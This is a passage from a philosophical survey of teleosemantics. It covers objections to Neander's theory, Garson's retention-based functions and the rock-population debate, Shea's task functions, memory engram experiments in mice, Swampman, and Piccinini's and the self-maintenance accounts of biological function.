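The opposite difficulty for Neander's theory is that some perceptions seem to represent things that do not cause them. Todd Ganson raised this objection in 2021 about the perception of distance. If the surface on the bulging side of a curved outline is usually nearer than the surface on the other side, a visual system could use this regularity to judge which surface is nearer. But the surface's distance did not cause the outline to curve, so it did not cause the judgement either. By Neander's theory, the judgement would not represent distance.

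She could point out that vision also uses cues that do depend causally on distance, such as the difference between the images in the two eyes. If both kinds of cue produce the same state, selection may have favoured that state for responding to distance through the causal cues, and the curve would be another way to trigger it. This reply would not help if an animal judged distance only from cues that do not depend causally on it. Collier's version of the theory avoids the problem by requiring a state to vary with what it represents, whether or not the two are causally connected. But T5.2 cells vary with prey as well as with worm-like shapes, so this version brings back prey as a second content, which Neander wanted to exclude.

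E. J. Green made a related objection in 2017. When something moves across our field of view, we seem to see one object changing place. According to Green, Neander's causal requirement implies that we see only that there is an object here, then an object there.

Another problem is how states that never occurred while selection was shaping the system get their content. Neander appealed to similarity, which works much as Millikan's mapping rule does. If a system has the function of producing states whose relations to one another mirror the relations between the things it responds to, a new state represents whatever has the corresponding place among those things. Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that this gives a definite answer. In their example, a system has five states for acceleration. Past selection fixed the content of three: S1 represents no acceleration, S2 represents up to 1 metre per second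 squared, and S5 represents more than 5. S3 and S4 have never occurred. They might represent 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, or 1 to 2 and 2 to 5. Assuming equal steps doesn't settle which, because Neander allows the states to distort the distances between the things they represent.

Mendelovici and Bourget also argue that Neander's theory excludes a kind of error that may be common. Some philosophers think that colours, as we see them, are simple properties distinct from the ways surfaces reflect light. If so, a healthy visual system whose function is to respond to reflected light may misrepresent surfaces all the time. Her theory implies instead that the system's states just represent the ways surfaces reflect light. Mendelovici and Bourget suspect that she would have accepted this. Their main worry is that the theory suits the unconscious states that cognitive scientists posit, but may not explain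 familiar experiences such as tasting coffee, with which her book begins.

Millikan objected that the concept TOMORROW cannot get its content from its causes, because no tomorrow has ever caused anyone to think about it. This does not refute Neander, since TOMORROW is not a sensory representation and her theory was not meant to cover it. But she assumed that the content of most thoughts derives somehow from the content of sensory states, so someone who accepts her theory still has to explain how a person gets from states that respond to colours, shapes and movements to a thought about the next day.

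## Learning, retention and stored information, 2011 to 2026

People read using a patch of cortex called the visual word form area. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection has had little chance to favour this patch for recognising words. Neander's definition of function therefore does not imply that it is supposed to recognise them. Millikan could say that it has a derived function, which it gets from the mechanisms that let people learn. Since 2011 Garson has defended the more direct view that a part of the brain gains a new function when the brain keeps it, rather than a rival, because of what it does.

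Brains keep parts because of what those parts do, and they also store information. These are different things, but they are easy to confuse. An office may keep a kettle for years because it boils water. It may keep old invoices just as long, and they contain information about the past whether or not anyone looks at them.

### Synapses that outlast their rivals

A synapse is a junction where a neuron passes signals to another cell. In a newborn rat, several neurons have synapses on each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one neuron does, because the synapses compete for the fibre and those of the other neurons withdraw. The remaining synapse persists without reproducing.

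In Millikan's theory, an item gets a function directly only if it belongs to a line of copies. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) drops this requirement. In Garson's generalised theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it reproduce more, or just last longer, than its rivals within a population.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, illustrates this with an experiment that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published in 1963. Most cells in one layer of a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, after a few months most of them respond only to the open eye, even once the other is uncovered. Kittens with both eyes covered keep the normal proportion of cells that respond to both, so lack of use cannot be the whole explanation. The synapses from the open eye seem to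 displace the others. For Garson, a surviving synapse has the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain because doing so is why it survived.

His main argument is that anyone who accepts the older theory has the same reasons to accept his. Selected-effect functions are attractive because they separate a trait's function from its lucky side effects, help to explain why the trait exists, and allow it to malfunction. Functions based on a history of retention do all of this too, so requiring that a trait be copied looks arbitrary. If disease silenced the kitten's synapse, for example, the synapse would be malfunctioning, because it would fail to do what the brain had kept it for.

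Not every lasting change in the brain gives rise to a function in this way. When one neuron often activates another, the connection between them tends to get stronger, a principle known as Hebb's rule. If no other connection loses out, Garson thinks that this can at most amplify a function the connection already has. How many new functions people acquire therefore depends on how much of the brain's development is competitive, which neuroscientists dispute. (Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights without obviously choosing between rivals, raises the same question.)

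If the theory is right, teleosemantics can explain more contents without building them out of inherited ones. Garson adapts an example from the zoologist J. Z. Young, in which a neuron in an octopus fires when the octopus sees a crab. The neuron has two equally strong synapses, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the attack synapse. The retreat synapse now has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs. On a theory like Papineau's, the neuron's signal could then represent a dangerous crab, even if no crab had ever harmed the octopus's ancestors.

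An item's new function can conflict with an old one. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex, but in an addict it may also acquire the function of pursuing cocaine at the expense of those things. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg has objected to this consequence. Garson accepts it and points out that the older theory allows such conflicts too, because selection can act on groups as well as individuals. Sexual aggression in water striders, for instance, may help an individual male and harm his group.

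### The trouble with rocks

Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they erode more slowly. But it would be odd to say that the function of a rock's hardness is to resist erosion, or that a hard rock has malfunctioned if it erodes.

Garson replied that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. A rock on a beach wears away at the same rate whatever happens to the others. Neander then asked him to imagine the rocks in a pile, where the waves make them grind against each other and the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. Garson answered with a measure of how closely the members of a group interact:

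linkage = pairs that affect each other / all possible pairs.

In a pyramid of ten rocks, with four at the bottom and one at the top, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 18/45 = 0.4. For the synapses on a rat's muscle fibre, the linkage is close to 1 because there is only one place, and whichever synapse takes it excludes the rest.

This does not work for other groups of rocks. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, notes that in a pile of three rocks every pair can touch, which gives a linkage of 3/3 = 1. Brandon Conley put the rocks in a machine that shakes them until they have all collided with one another. Peter Schulte, who used a rockfall to make the same point, also suggested a solution. Two mice running for the same pellet are competing because the faster one harms the other by the same act that benefits itself. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one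 gains nothing and wears away a little itself.

In 2024 Garson conceded that his earlier reply had failed and adopted a modified version of Schulte's idea. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking also harms others in the course of helping itself, but this is not competition. Garson now thinks the important thing is that the animals use something in common. He defines a population as individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because, by using shared resources, they affect each other's ability to use them. Synapses compete for a muscle fibre in this way, but rocks in a tumbler do not use anything up.

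The words "of the same type" are there because different species can also share resources. Birds and crabs may eat the same prey, as Roloff notes, but biologists do not treat them as one population. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this clause is either arbitrary, as Garson said of the copying requirement, or too weak to exclude competition between species. It proposes counting only "selection for service". On a natural reading, a synapse would qualify because it serves the animal that contains it, but a hard rock would not qualify because it serves nothing.

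Roloff raises a related worry about where a population of neurons ends. A neuron's survival depends on the survival of its animal, which competes with other animals for food. The other animals' neurons are of the same type and depend on the same food, so they may belong to the same population. But to explain why the octopus kept one synapse, we need to compare it with its rival in the same brain, not with synapses in a neighbouring octopus. Garson's revision does not obviously solve this problem.

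Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, accepts that rocks have functions. He denies that selection requires interaction, since if two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth, the one that divides faster becomes more common without affecting the other. But he considers the functions of rocks very weak, because copying lets useful changes spread and accumulate into something as complex as an eye, while a set of rocks can only shrink. He suggests measuring functions by how much adaptation selection has produced, which would make a heart's function far stronger than a rock's. Garson replies that biologists do not think anything has gone wrong when a rock erodes. He also defends the interaction requirement, arguing that whether things interact is a fact about the world. If a population were just whatever lives in a certain region, functions would depend on where an investigator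 drew the boundary.

Roloff prefers to keep the copying requirement. Retention explains why a particular thing is still around, but not why a trait has spread, so he regards the functions it creates as marginal cases at best. The brain probably has an evolved mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that led to success, and the octopus's synapse can get a derived function from that mechanism. But the copying requirement also has odd consequences. Clay crystals may go through something like natural selection, and the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate the smoothest ball bearings, yet neither the crystals nor the ball bearings seem to gain functions this way.

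Whether rocks have functions matters less for a theory of representation than this debate might suggest. Even if a rock's hardness had the function of resisting erosion, it would not represent anything, because no state of the rock guides anything else. A theory can attribute functions widely if it requires more than a function for representation.

### Shea's conditions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets out such a theory for the unconscious states that cognitive scientists study, leaving conscious states and ordinary beliefs aside. He begins with what a whole system achieves. An outcome is what he calls a task function of the system if:

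1. the system produces it robustly, which means in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions; and
2. producing it has helped the system's lineage to evolve, or has led the system to learn to produce it, or has helped an individual organism to survive.

Deliberate design can replace the second condition, though not in an explanation of where content first comes from. Representation also requires inner states whose relation to the world the system can exploit. These states might correlate with something in the world, as a neuron's firing does with a sound, or share its structure, as a map does. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the system performs its task function.

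Shea's own example is a simple machine that moves along a line. Suppose there is a power source 10 metres from one end. An inner register r varies with the machine's position, another register t holds a target, and the machine computes

δ = t − r.

The value of δ drives the wheels. At first t changes at random, but it stops changing when the machine happens to find power, and it now holds 10. If someone puts the machine down at 4 metres, δ is 6 and the machine rolls forward until δ reaches 0. It reaches the power source from any starting point, and it has learned to do so because getting there gave it power, so reaching the source is a task function. We can explain its success by saying that r represents its position and δ represents how far it has to go. If a fault then adds 2 to r, the machine stops at 8 metres, and we can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented its position.

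An identical machine might come together by chance when an earthquake hits a workshop. It too would roll to the 10-metre mark from anywhere on the line. But if a jolt changed t to 7, there would be no reason to call this a fault and not just a new destination. Shea thinks that the machine needs a history before it can fail, though a short one is enough. Once it has recharged at 10 metres a few times, and is still running as a result, stopping at 7 is a mistake. (His definition reserves survival for organisms, so the version in which the machine learns is the safer example.)

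Shea relies on actual past effects partly because almost any behaviour would be useful in some circumstances. He keeps his list of processes short for a similar reason, to exclude cases like the leaking hose imagined by critics of Wright. The hose leaks poisonous gas that knocks out everyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because of its effects, but not through evolution, learning or the survival of an organism, so it has no task function. Rocks have no task functions either, because lasting longer is not something a rock does in response to different inputs.

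Shea's account of learning bears on the dispute between Garson and Roloff. Babies learn to recognise people by their faces. The mechanism behind this presumably evolved for telling people apart, so a baby's new ability to recognise her aunt can get a precise function from it. Classical conditioning is much more general. Its evolved function may be only to track something useful that goes with the input, which leaves it unclear what a new association is for. Feedback can make the function specific, because the function then depends on the result that led the animal to repeat its behaviour. Derived functions may therefore be enough for faces but too vague for much of what animals learn by reward. A drawback of relying on feedback is that a rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres is performing a task function, although this does it no good. Shea accepts this as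 a marginal case.

### Using information now or later

On Shea's theory, storage is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. The machine's register r changes with every movement and affects the wheels at once, whereas register t may hold the same number for weeks before the machine uses it. Both can represent. Suppose the machine also has a counter that records how far its wheels have turned but is connected to nothing else inside it. A mechanic could read the counter, but it does not help to explain how the machine finds power, so it represents nothing for the machine.

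But storing information adds a way of being wrong, because stored information has more time to go out of date than a signal the system uses at once. If someone moves the power source to 15 metres while the machine is away, t still holds 10. That value is correct if t represents where the source was and incorrect if it represents where the source is. The machine needs power now, so its task favours the second content, and t has become false without changing.

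Dretske, Millikan and Neander do not require storage either. The American philosopher John Haugeland came closer to requiring it in 1991. According to the summary in Westberg and Främling's *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations* (2021), he held that a system represents when it coordinates its behaviour with things that are not always reliably present to it. Someone who sets out for a museum cannot see it yet, so something in her head must stand in for it. A flower that follows the sun needs no stand-in, because the sunlight is always there as it does so. Haugeland also required stand-ins to be capable of error and to belong to a general scheme that the system can use in many situations.

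His criterion concerns absence rather than storage, since a person can also plan a visit to a museum that nobody has built. It identifies an important ability, but as a test for all representation it would probably exclude the nerve fibres that keep our eyes steady, because the head is normally turning when they signal that it is. Yet the same fibres wrongly signal that the head is turning when someone has just stopped spinning on a chair.

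In *What does it mean to represent*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue for a similar restriction. Saying that each falling domino in a row represents the fall that caused it adds nothing, as with the current in a doorbell wire. They conclude that a representation must be causally decoupled from what it represents, so that it can occur when the thing is absent. This explains how it can serve memory and imagination, and how it can be wrong. But error requires only that a state can sometimes occur without its object. A rabbit's alarm does this when a shadow sets it off, even if the alarm lasts no longer than the shadow.

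They also object that a history of selection lies outside the animal and so has no causal role in it. Like Wu, they want the animal itself to be able to discover its mistakes, as when a "snake" turns out to be a rope. Ancestral frogs do not move a frog's tongue today, but teleosemanticists appeal to history only to explain why the frog has this mechanism and what counts as its failure. They explain the tongue's movement by nerves and muscles.

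### Activity that outlasts the stimulus

Neuroscientists have studied a clear case of neural activity standing in for something absent. A monkey looks at a point on a screen while a light flashes briefly elsewhere. After a delay of a few seconds, the monkey has to look at the place where the light was. Some neurons in its prefrontal cortex keep firing throughout the delay, each mainly for lights in a particular place. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* notes that this activity is weaker before the monkey makes a memory error.

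In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Eric Thomson and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini used delay-period activity to argue that neuroscientists observe and manipulate representations rather than merely posit them. During the delay there is no light for the neurons to respond to, so their firing is hard to dismiss as a reaction to a present stimulus. The firing carries information about where the light was and helps guide the eyes there. Thomson and Piccinini do not require this kind of storage for representation, since they also count sensory states that respond to what is in front of the animal.

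It is less clear that continuous firing always carries the remembered information. Riggall and Postle scanned people's brains while they remembered a visual motion. Activity stayed high during the delay in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, but a computer program trained to recognise patterns in the scans could not identify the remembered motion from these regions. It could identify the motion from regions where activity was not raised. Brain scans are coarse, so the frontal cortex may still have held this information, but the result shows that a region can be active while someone is remembering without being the best place to look for what they remember.

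### Silent traces in mice

Some information may survive in the brain even when an animal has no ordinary way of recalling it. Tomás Ryan, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues tested this in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015). An engram is the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. Their mice learned to associate a certain box with an electric shock. Neurons in one part of the hippocampus that were active during the training began to produce a protein that made them sensitive to light. Right after the training, some mice got a drug that blocks protein production, and others got a saline injection.

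A day later the researchers put the mice back in the box. The drugged mice froze in fear much less than the others, so they seemed to have forgotten the shock. The researchers then moved them to a different box and shone light on the labelled cells, switching it on and off every three minutes. With the light on, the drugged mice froze too. Their labelled cells lacked the stronger synapses that normally follow such learning but had kept their specific pattern of connections.

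Roy and colleagues reported in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (2017) that light could still bring back the fear eight days after training. They also made the labelled cells produce more of a protein that increases the number of contact points for synapses. After this, the original box alone made the mice freeze.

Activating the trace with light shows what it can do, but does not establish its function. The experimenters supplied a signal that normally comes from the animal's surroundings, as when an electrode makes a toad snap with no prey present. Whether the trace is *supposed* to warn the mouse about the box depends on how it arose, and the theories differ about this. Millikan could give it a derived function, since it came from a mechanism for learning about danger and a defective product can keep its function. But Roloff's condition requires the mechanism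 to have worked in roughly the Normal way, and the drug may have disturbed it too much. On Garson's theory, the trace has no obvious function of its own, because it has not yet done anything that could explain why the brain kept it. Shea allows learning from a single experience, but the experience has to leave the animal disposed to act, and the drugged mice do not avoid or fear the box.

A silent trace contains the information, but it may or may not be a teleological representation. The trace is easier to classify in the mice treated with the additional protein, because the box now activates the trace and the trace makes them freeze, which is what the learning mechanism is for.

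### Memory without representation

Some authors deny that memory involves representation. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, defends this view with the example of fungi, which have no neurons. A fungus spreads through soil or wood as a network of fine threads. Some fungi regrow in the direction where they previously found food, even after being moved, and some cope better with stress for several cell divisions after an earlier exposure. Šekrst defines memory as an organism's capacity to change its behaviour based on past interactions with its environment. Past events alter the fungus's structure, and the altered structure influences where it grows, without any part of it needing to be a model of where the food is.

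A bent branch also keeps a trace of past forces, but Šekrst does not count this as memory, because the bend plays no part in keeping the tree alive. Her account therefore relies on function but not on representation. A teleosemanticist could object that if a fungus has the function of growing towards food, and a lasting change in its threads guides it there by matching the direction of the food, then the change meets something close to Millikan's conditions for representing that direction. Šekrst would reply that calling the change a representation only adds a label to an explanation that is already complete. This reply is strongest where the match with the world plays no part in how a lasting effect performs its function. A violinist's calluses, for example, are lasting effects of past pressure that carry information about which instrument she plays, but they protect her fingers by being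 thick, and would do so just as well if they carried no information about the violin.

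## Purpose fixed by the system's needs: Piccinini and the self-maintenance accounts, 1987 to 2026

On the theories of Millikan, Neander and Garson, an item has a function because of something that happened in the past. A creature that the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 seems to be a counterexample. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, known as Swampman, goes home and behaves as Davidson did, and Davidson's family and friends notice no difference. Swampman has no past, so these theories imply that his heart has no function when he first appears, even though it pumps blood as Davidson's did.

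Neander's definition bases a heart's function on what hearts did for the organism's ancestors. Swampman has no ancestors, so neither his heart nor his visual system has a function, although his heart pumps as well as Davidson's. If content depends on functions, his inner states are not about anything, so he can step out of the way of a cab without seeing it or believing that it is coming. Millikan's derived functions do not help, because the mechanisms that would have to pass them on have no functions. Under Shea's theory, functions can come from what has helped an individual survive, so Swampman could acquire some contents later, but he would start out with no thoughts.

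Many people find this absurd, and consciousness makes it harder to accept. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has the same sensation of red when he looks at a tomato as Davidson would. It then seems to him that something red is in front of him, which sounds like a representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that physical duplicates must have the same experiences. Neander and Papineau instead allowed that a creature could be conscious without representing anything.

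### Is Swampman a counterexample?

Neander argued in 1991 that appearances mislead us when we assign functions to Swampman's organs. In nature, only selection produces anything as intricate as an eye, so when we see an eye we assume it is for seeing. That assumption is wrong in an imaginary case where the eye arose by accident. This argument may explain our judgments about Swampman's organs, but it works less well for his thoughts, because we credit people with thoughts based on what they say and do, and Swampman says and does the same things as Davidson.

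In 1996 Neander and Millikan compared the question of whether Swampman could represent things with one about water. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but no such water could exist, because water is H₂O. If representation consists in having a certain history, we can likewise imagine a Swampman who represents things, but no such Swampman could exist. According to *What really lives in the swamp?*, Millikan thought history mattered so much because the members of a real kind must be alike for a good reason. Otherwise, studying some of them would be no guide to the rest. Human brains are similar because humans have common ancestors. On her view, Swampman's brain resembles ours only by luck, so he does not belong to our species, and his inner states do not belong to the kind *representation*.

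One problem with this reply is moral. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that it would be wrong because they might be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On this common view, killing is clearly wrong only when the victim can make plans and form relationships, which requires representation.

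Papineau decided that the intuition about Swampman might be right but was irrelevant. Teleosemantics, as he now understood it, is a claim about the actual world, where the states that play the role of beliefs are products of selection. Other states might play that role in another world, and we would care about them too. As an analogy, he describes a traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert who finds a liquid just like water except in its chemical composition. The traveller would be glad to drink it, but this does not show that our water isn't H₂O.

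This reply makes the theory depend on there being few or no real Swamppeople, and Papineau accepts that it would be false if there were plenty. *Functions and mental representation* (Sebastián 2017) describes a way to use existing genetic engineering to produce human-like individuals who, like Swamppeople, are not products of natural selection in the required sense. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) makes a similar argument using only actual organisms. Sebastián's case need not be fatal, since an engineered person would still learn, and on Garson's or Shea's theory learning can create functions independently of evolution.

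Schulte raised a different objection in 2020. Water is water because it is H₂O, which explains how it behaves, and not because it covers 71 per cent of the earth. A history of selection does not explain how a belief behaves now, since Swampman's states behave the same way without one. In his reply, *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), Papineau concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. He still thinks that it unites representations as a natural kind, and that what unites a kind need not lie inside its members. This is plausible for species, whose members share an ancestry, but it is less obvious that representation is such a kind.

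*What really lives in the swamp?* also uses Swampman in a new way, to test whether explanations that cite representations rely on their history. If a physics laboratory popped into existence in a universe without conscious beings, our explanations of quantum experiments would succeed there exactly as they do here, so they do not rely on anyone's being conscious. The argument does not require that such a laboratory could exist. Similarly, we might explain how Swampman gets home by attributing a mental map of the town to him. If this explanation works as well as it does for Davidson, it does not rely on the map's history, whether or not Swampman's map is a genuine representation. Papineau's reply does not answer this argument, which is about our explanations of real people. But history still explains why Davidson's map matches the town, whereas Swampman's matches it by coincidence.

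The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that a system can have something like a purpose without having a history. On this view, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can explain them well as aiming at accuracy, much as we explain a grandmaster's chess moves by the desire to win. This fits the intuition that Swampman's thoughts have meaning, but it raises the same worry as Hacohen's account, that content depends on how we explain things. Other philosophers have looked for purposes in what an organism needs, which does not depend on anyone's explanation.

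### What would help, and what does help

The philosopher Bence Nanay proposed in 2010 that, roughly, a part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. In 2014 he added that a state of the kind that guides action most directly represents a condition if carrying information about that condition would contribute to fitness. On this view, Swampman has functions and contents from the start, because a state carrying information about the cab would help him.

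The word "would" allows for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin, but doing so would help, so that is still its function. However, many other things would help too. Retractable metal claws might be useful to Garson, yet his hands are not malfunctioning without them. Nanay's full definition takes into account how close such possibilities are to the actual world. But the more damaged a gland is, the more remote the possibility of it working, so a limit strict enough to exclude the claws might also exclude the function of a badly damaged gland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Artiga and Garson among the theory's critics.

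In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Corey Maley and Piccinini define a teleological function as a stable causal contribution to an objective goal of organisms in a biological population. In Piccinini's later work, the biological goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini give the example of a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar. New traits are a problem for selected-effect theories, but on the goal-contribution theory this trait has a function right away because it already helps.

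Evolved abilities can also help in new situations. Piccinini's *Functions Drives Structural Development* describes how a skin graft gets its blood supply. Capillaries in the graft connect with those in the surrounding tissue, and new ones grow to complete the network, guided partly by chemical signals between cells. These abilities presumably did not evolve for skin grafts, but Piccinini holds that they are still performing their function.

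A single lucky benefit is not enough to give something a function. In one of Dong and Piccinini's examples, a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office. Headaches do not have the function of saving people from bombs, because they don't do so regularly. But some side effects are regularly useful. Doctors listen to hearts to detect disease, so the thumping must save many lives. If a regular contribution to survival is enough for a function, hearts have the function of thumping wherever doctors use stethoscopes. Piccinini could accept this result, or deny that the contribution is regular enough. The selected-effect theory avoids the problem, because selection did not favour hearts for their sound.

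A theory of function should also specify how often a part ought to do its job. Piccinini's *Teleological Functions* credits the philosopher Elselijn Kingma with a case that exposed a fault in an earlier version of his theory. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or because a poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little to the organism's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini distinguishes the cases by appealing to the organism's limited resources. During exercise, the stomach stops because the muscles need blood that digestion would otherwise use, which is a trade-off between functions that the poisoning does not involve.

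### From useful signals to simulations

Piccinini uses these functions to explain content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his 2020 account, a sensory state R represents that p if:

1. the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it so that R carries the information that p; and
2. R can guide behaviour with respect to the fact that p.

Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, uses a much weaker notion of information than Dretske's. A state R carries information about a condition C if it makes C more probable:

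P(C | R) > P(C).

Suppose a hawk is near a rabbit at one moment in a hundred, and one alarm in eleven is correct. The probability of a hawk is 0.01 in general and about 0.09 when the alarm goes off, so the alarm carries information about hawks even though it is usually false. It also carries information about moving shadows, but the second condition may exclude shadows because running away is a way of dealing with hawks and not with shadows.

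Piccinini does not expect basic representations to have fully determinate content. He thinks it does not matter whether we label the content of a frog's state "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing", as long as these labels pick out the same things in the frog's habitat. This leaves open how to describe the content when the labels pick out different things, as they would if the pond also had small, dark beetles that the frog could not digest.

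Piccinini's 2022 paper concentrates on brains that build a simulation of the body and its surroundings. A simulation here is a system of inner states that shares some of the structure of what it represents and can change in step with it. The brain uses the simulation to guide movement, and updates it with information from the senses and from its own commands to the muscles. This suggests an answer to the problem of distal content. As someone walks around a chair, the image on her retina keeps changing but the chair stays the same. To predict what she will see next, and to act on it, her brain has to keep track of the chair.

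Piccinini also uses simulations to give a new account of error. On a dark night, someone's brain might simulate a cow when she sees a horse. As she approaches, the animal looks less and less like a cow, and it does not moo. A HORSE simulation would have predicted this better, and a properly working brain will switch to one. Piccinini concludes that a system misrepresents when it uses a representation that makes worse predictions than another available to it. He prefers this to accounts in which evolution or an initial learning period determines the content, partly because brains never stop learning. But his account seems to miss some mistakes. A child who knows about cows but not horses may have no better representation available, yet she is wrong to take a horse for a cow.

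This account explains error mainly in terms of prediction and only slightly in terms of needs, but needs still affect which simulations a brain learns to build. Piccinini argues that an animal's learning depends on affect, by which he means inner signals that evaluate the state of the organism and its surroundings and lead it to choose actions that meet its needs.

Piccinini's *Nonnatural Mental Representation* (2020) extends the theory to thoughts about things that are not there. Someone can picture a museum that nobody has built without believing it exists. To do this, her brain has to run a simulation without input from the senses and keep track of how the simulation differs from her actual surroundings. Without that tracking, she might take the museum to be real.

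### Parts that keep each other going

A living body, unlike a rock, lasts only as long as it keeps working, and its parts depend on each other. The heart needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define a part's function as what it contributes to maintaining the organisation that in turn maintains the part. So on their account, Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it starts to beat. Dong and Piccinini find this mostly compatible with their own account, since maintaining oneself amounts to survival and development.

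Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the heart's function is to pump because the liver, the lungs and the other organs need it to pump in order to keep going. The needs of the rest of the body also determine how fast an organ should work. Someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster.

Some things keep themselves going without seeming to have purposes, such as the leak in the hose that Wright's critics imagined. Barandiaran and Rama contrast simple self-maintaining patterns, such as whirlpools, with organisms. Unlike the leak, organisms produce their own parts and separate themselves from their surroundings, for example with a membrane.

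Bickhard's *Levels of Representationality* explains how purposes can give rise to something like content. A thermostat can keep a room warm only if the room does not lose heat too fast. The thermostat's way of working presupposes this condition, though nothing inside it records the condition. Bickhard also describes a man so cautious around women that his behaviour would be appropriate only if they were dangerous, though he might sincerely deny believing that they are. A system presupposes the conditions under which its way of pursuing a goal tends to succeed, and these presuppositions can be false. The idea is close to Millikan's, except that success depends on the system's present goal rather than on what helped its ancestors.

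Barandiaran and Rama apply self-maintenance to behaviour as well as bodies. A habit gets stronger each time someone acts on it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but they think a network of interdependent habits can form a self-maintaining system with its own standards. Behaviour within such a system has a goal if the agent starts it for the sake of that goal, adjusts it when something gets in the way, and stops when she has succeeded or has reason to give up.

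Barandiaran and Rama illustrate their account with a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in babies. A baby finds a toy several times at place A. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A again. On their account, the error is a failure of coordination between the baby's goals and her established ways of acting. She is trying to get the toy, and her habit of reaching for A no longer serves that goal, so we can see that she has made a mistake without knowing anything about her ancestors.

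### Parts that fail and traits that harm

Self-maintenance accounts need to explain how a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, since it no longer helps to maintain the body. On Barandiaran and Rama's formulation, it keeps this function because the other organs still need it to pump. But a system can adjust to a loss. If someone has been blind from birth, neither her habits nor the rest of her body rely on her eyes. If a function is what the rest of the system presupposes, her eyes do not seem to have the function of seeing, so they would not be malfunctioning.

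Piccinini can say that they are, because other eyes of the same type do contribute to people's goals. But then we need to know what makes two things the same type. Suppose Swampman's pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. Dong and Piccinini approve of an account by Brandon Conley, who compares an item with similar items in similar systems. Swampman's gland is very similar to ours, so on this account it malfunctions. But if types depend on common descent, his gland is not of the same type as ours, so it does not malfunction.

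An appeal to history may be hard to avoid for ordinary organisms too. If a pollutant damaged every pineal gland in a species, no living member's gland would contribute anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Maley and Piccinini let the relevant population extend into the past. The glands can then be said to malfunction, but only because of what earlier glands did.

Some traits help others at their bearer's expense. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so her sting does not help maintain her. For Piccinini, the sting can still have the function of helping the other bees. A self-maintenance theorist could reply that it helps maintain the hive, but then its function seems to depend on which system we have in mind. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* proposes a mixed theory that keeps the history of selection and adds a subordinate requirement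 about contributing to goals, with the aim of assigning neither too many functions nor too few.

Smoking raises the opposite problem, since the habit sustains itself while harming the smoker. It may also support other habits, such as taking breaks with friends, and so seem to have a function within the web of habits. Barandiaran and Rama could accept that what maintains someone's way of life may damage her body, much as Garson accepted conflicting functions in addiction. Smoking serves none of Piccinini's biological goals, but his *Functional Mechanisms* also recognises nonbiological goals, which are any other goals that organisms pursue. By this standard, a cigarette lighter can have a function simply because people want to smoke.

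These additional goals cannot help explain how content first arises, because pursuing them often involves having thoughts about them. The explanation has to start from biological goals, and Piccinini's test for these requires no observer. Biological goals are conditions that take work to achieve, and a population whose members all failed to achieve them would eventually die out. Reproduction clearly passes this test. Helping others passes it for people, whose babies need years of care, but perhaps not for solitary animals that abandon their eggs.

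Organisms that stopped reproducing would die out, but it does not follow that they are *supposed* to reproduce. Piccinini uses "goal" only in the minimal sense that his test defines. What contributes to survival is then a matter of fact, but the theorist decides that such contributions should count as functions. The selected-effect theory has a further reason to single out certain effects, namely that they explain why the trait exists. Self-maintenance accounts have a similar reason, because a heart's pumping helps to explain why that heart is still there.

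### Machines with nothing to lose

On Piccinini's account, artifacts and organs have functions in the same way. A thermostat helps keep people warm, so that is its function, but the goal is theirs. A new gadget has a function as soon as it is regularly useful, and a broken one keeps its function if others of its type work. An inventor's first model that has never worked is a harder case. It contributes to nothing and no others of its type exist, yet we would naturally say that it fails to do what it is for. Millikan could say that it has a function derived from the inventor's intention.

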